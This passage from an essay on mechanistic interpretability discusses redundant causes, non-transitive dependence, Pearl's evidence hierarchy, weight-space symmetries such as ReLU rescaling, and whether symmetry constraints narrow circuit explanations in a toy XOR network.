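*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes redundancy in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates. The two paths in Network C meet in an OR gate. Removing one path has no effect when both are active, but switching one on changes the output when neither is active. An AND gate has the opposite pattern, so testing in only one direction is risky. With an ADDER gate, removing an input or switching one on changes the total.

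It is unclear how often large models have strictly redundant causes. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had found backup heads and shown that redundancy is common. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one makes a measurable difference. This weakens the objection to methods that measure small effects, but researchers often discard components whose effects fall below a threshold, so they can still miss redundant ones.

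### Dependence that does not carry through

Mueller also objects that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived without it.

Symmetric computations often produce this pattern. Suppose we keep only h₁ and h₂ in Network C and start with the input (1, 0). Setting h₁ to 0 changes the output, so the output depends on h₁. Swapping the input bits turns h₁ off, so h₁ depends on their order. But the swap also turns h₂ on, which keeps the output the same, so the output does not depend on the order of the bits. We should expect dependence not to be transitive whenever an invariant output comes from parts that exchange roles.

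Readers who follow a circuit diagram's arrows from input to output may wrongly assume that the first node affects the last. Mueller recommends reading each arrow as a claim only about the two nodes it joins, unless everything from the first node to the last has to pass through the node between them.

This also affects which nodes a circuit should contain. An earlier study had found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. One of its features promoted the next number, but the circuit didn't show what produced that feature. Mueller repeated the search, targeting that feature instead of the model's answer. The new search revealed a chain from detectors for specific numbers to detectors for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. Some of the features in this chain were missing from the original circuit. Including every feature's causes would make circuits enormous, so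 researchers have to choose between a shorter description and a fuller one.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The XOR experiment moved from observations to interventions and then to counterfactuals. These are the three levels of a hierarchy introduced by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation. Joshi and colleagues use this hierarchy to specify what interpretability experiments can establish, taking a language model's refusals as their example.

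| Evidence | What it can support | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: some activations correlate with refusal | We can predict refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new prompts |
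| Counterfactual: for one harmful prompt that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that run | The same change will work on other prompts |

The gap between the levels also exists outside neural networks. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observations do not determine the results of interventions and counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them cannot reveal the difference, but a magnet can. Similarly, explanations that perform equally well on one set of tests may perform differently on another.

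They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. In roughly half, the wording could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supports. They classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the result concerns how readers might interpret the claims. They stress that it does not mean the findings are unreliable.

In one of their examples, researchers patch a circuit, see the behaviour change, and call the circuit *the* mechanism. The experiment shows that intervening on the circuit is sufficient to change the behaviour on average. It does not establish the counterfactual claim that the circuit is necessary for a particular answer, or the further claim that no other circuit would do. In Network C, each small circuit can produce the answer 1 on (1, 0), but neither is necessary or unique.

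Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims hard to verify. Rerunning the network with one activation changed can settle some of them, but researchers must still decide what else to hold fixed. A main head may look necessary if we remove it and keep its backup heads at their old values, but it may not if we let the backups respond. Both results are correct because the two experiments test different counterfactuals. The abstract of the conference version also describes counterfactuals as predictions about unseen examples. These are even harder to verify, because rerunning the network on one prompt gives little evidence about the next.

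### Changing the weights but not the function

In the examples above, one fixed set of weights had several explanations. Many sets of weights can also compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations of a network's weights that leave its outputs or its loss unchanged. The simplest swaps two hidden neurons along with all their connections.

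ReLU networks also allow rescaling. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, and the next layer receives exactly what it received before. Here is h₁ from Network C with c = 10:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights from p and q | 1 and −1 | 10 and −10 |
| Activation on (1, 0) | 1 | 10 |
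| Outgoing weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the sum on (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution after replacing the activation with its average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Network's output on (0, 0) after setting the activation to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two versions give the same output for every input, including inputs other than 0 and 1. Deleting the neuron, replacing its activation with its average, or copying its activation from another input has the same effect in both. Setting the activation to 1 has different effects, because 1 is the neuron's full activation in the first version and a tenth of it in the second.

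A tanh neuron allows a change of sign instead, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping signs and exchanging neurons therefore gives 2² × 2! = 8 equivalent versions of each hidden layer in the trained XOR network. The two layers together have 64 versions, provided that the neurons all differ and none is useless.

Zhao and colleagues review theorems showing that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function on all inputs must have the same weights, up to exchanges and sign flips of hidden units. In principle, then, observing the XOR network's output on every possible input could determine its weights almost completely. It would not determine the explanation, because the candidate explanations tied in a network whose weights the researchers already knew. The ambiguity in the explanation is separate from the ambiguity in the weights, so removing the symmetries of the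 weights would still leave all six circuits of Network C.

### What a definition of a circuit should preserve

Rescaling and exchanging neurons change only how we write a network down, so they should not change what counts as a circuit. A definition should therefore not depend on a neuron's position in the list, the size of a single weight, or a fixed activation threshold. For example, a rule that keeps connections with weights above 0.5 would keep the outgoing connection of the original h₁ but discard the same connection after rescaling. Palumbo and colleagues' rule that a neuron is active above 0.5 can also give different results after rescaling, unless researchers first fix the scale.

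Several other properties do survive:

- which components are connected, apart from their names;
- the effect of removing a component or of giving it the value it has on another input;
- which inputs give a component the same value.

Definitions by symmetry still work when a neuron is rescaled, because its invariances and level sets do not depend on its scale. For example, if a change to the input leaves h₁ the same, it also leaves 10h₁ the same. Rescaling can disrupt alignments based on rotations, though, because stretching one coordinate can leave two perpendicular directions no longer perpendicular.

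The choice of nodes matters too. In an attention head, we can apply an invertible matrix to the query weights and a compensating one to the key weights. This changes the coordinates of the query vectors but not the attention scores, so a single coordinate, unlike a score, has no fixed meaning. Franco and colleagues decompose the matrix Ω, which combines the query and key weights and so stays the same.

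Requiring a circuit to survive *every* change of weights that preserves the outputs would be too strict. Setting the outgoing weights of h₃ and h₄ to 0 leaves Network C's four answers unchanged but removes one of the two mechanisms. Zhao and colleagues distinguish changes that preserve the function on all inputs from those that preserve it only on some data, and this change is of the second kind.

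Even preserving the function everywhere may be too weak a condition. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries that are not combinations of rescaling and exchanges. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 0 outputs 0 whether its bias is 0 or −1, and no rescaling turns one bias into the other. This example is trivial, but other hidden symmetries might reorganise the computation. A safer rule is to preserve circuits under changes that match the components of the original and changed networks one to one, with each pair carrying the same information.

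### Whether symmetry would leave fewer explanations

Suppose we accept a circuit only if its internal parts respect the symmetries of the task. I know of no study that has counted how many explanations pass before and after adding this requirement, so what follows is an inference from small examples.

XOR does not change when we swap its two input bits or flip both of them. We can require each of these changes to turn the activation of every neuron in a circuit into that of a neuron in the same circuit. Swapping p and q exchanges h₁ with h₂ and does not change h₃ or h₄. This excludes the two circuits that contain only one of h₁ and h₂, leaving four of the six. Flipping both bits also exchanges h₁ with h₂, but it turns h₄, which detects (1, 1), into a detector for (0, 0), and Network C has no such neuron. Every circuit that contains h₄ fails, so only {h₁, h₂} is left.

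The symmetry requirement has reduced six explanations to one, but the remaining explanation is incomplete. It covers only the tidier half of Network C. The other half contains a second mechanism that can produce every answer by itself, so deleting the tidier half would leave the behaviour intact.

Symmetry should also reduce the number of variants with different connections, though by less. If a circuit has six connections that we can freely include or omit, it has 2⁶ = 64 variants. If a symmetry pairs these connections, so that we must include or omit both members of a pair, 2³ = 8 variants remain, and these would still be tied on the test.

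In larger networks, the effect of requiring symmetry depends on whether the network is symmetric inside. Bökman and Kahl showed for image classifiers that an invariant output does not guarantee internal symmetry. If the true mechanism is asymmetric, the requirement excludes it and may leave only wrong explanations. In their reply to Barbiero and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues raise a similar worry that researchers who favour symmetries people find meaningful may overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but does not respect those symmetries. They also object that Barbiero and colleagues' proposal to define interpretability by symmetries does not specify which practical failures follow when an interpretability method violates one of its principles.

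It therefore seems better to treat an internal symmetry as a prediction to test than as a requirement for counting as a circuit. The existing XOR experiments would be a good place to start, because researchers can list all the circuits in such networks. They could count how many circuits remain after requiring each symmetry, then check whether those circuits predict the effects of new interventions better than the excluded ones.
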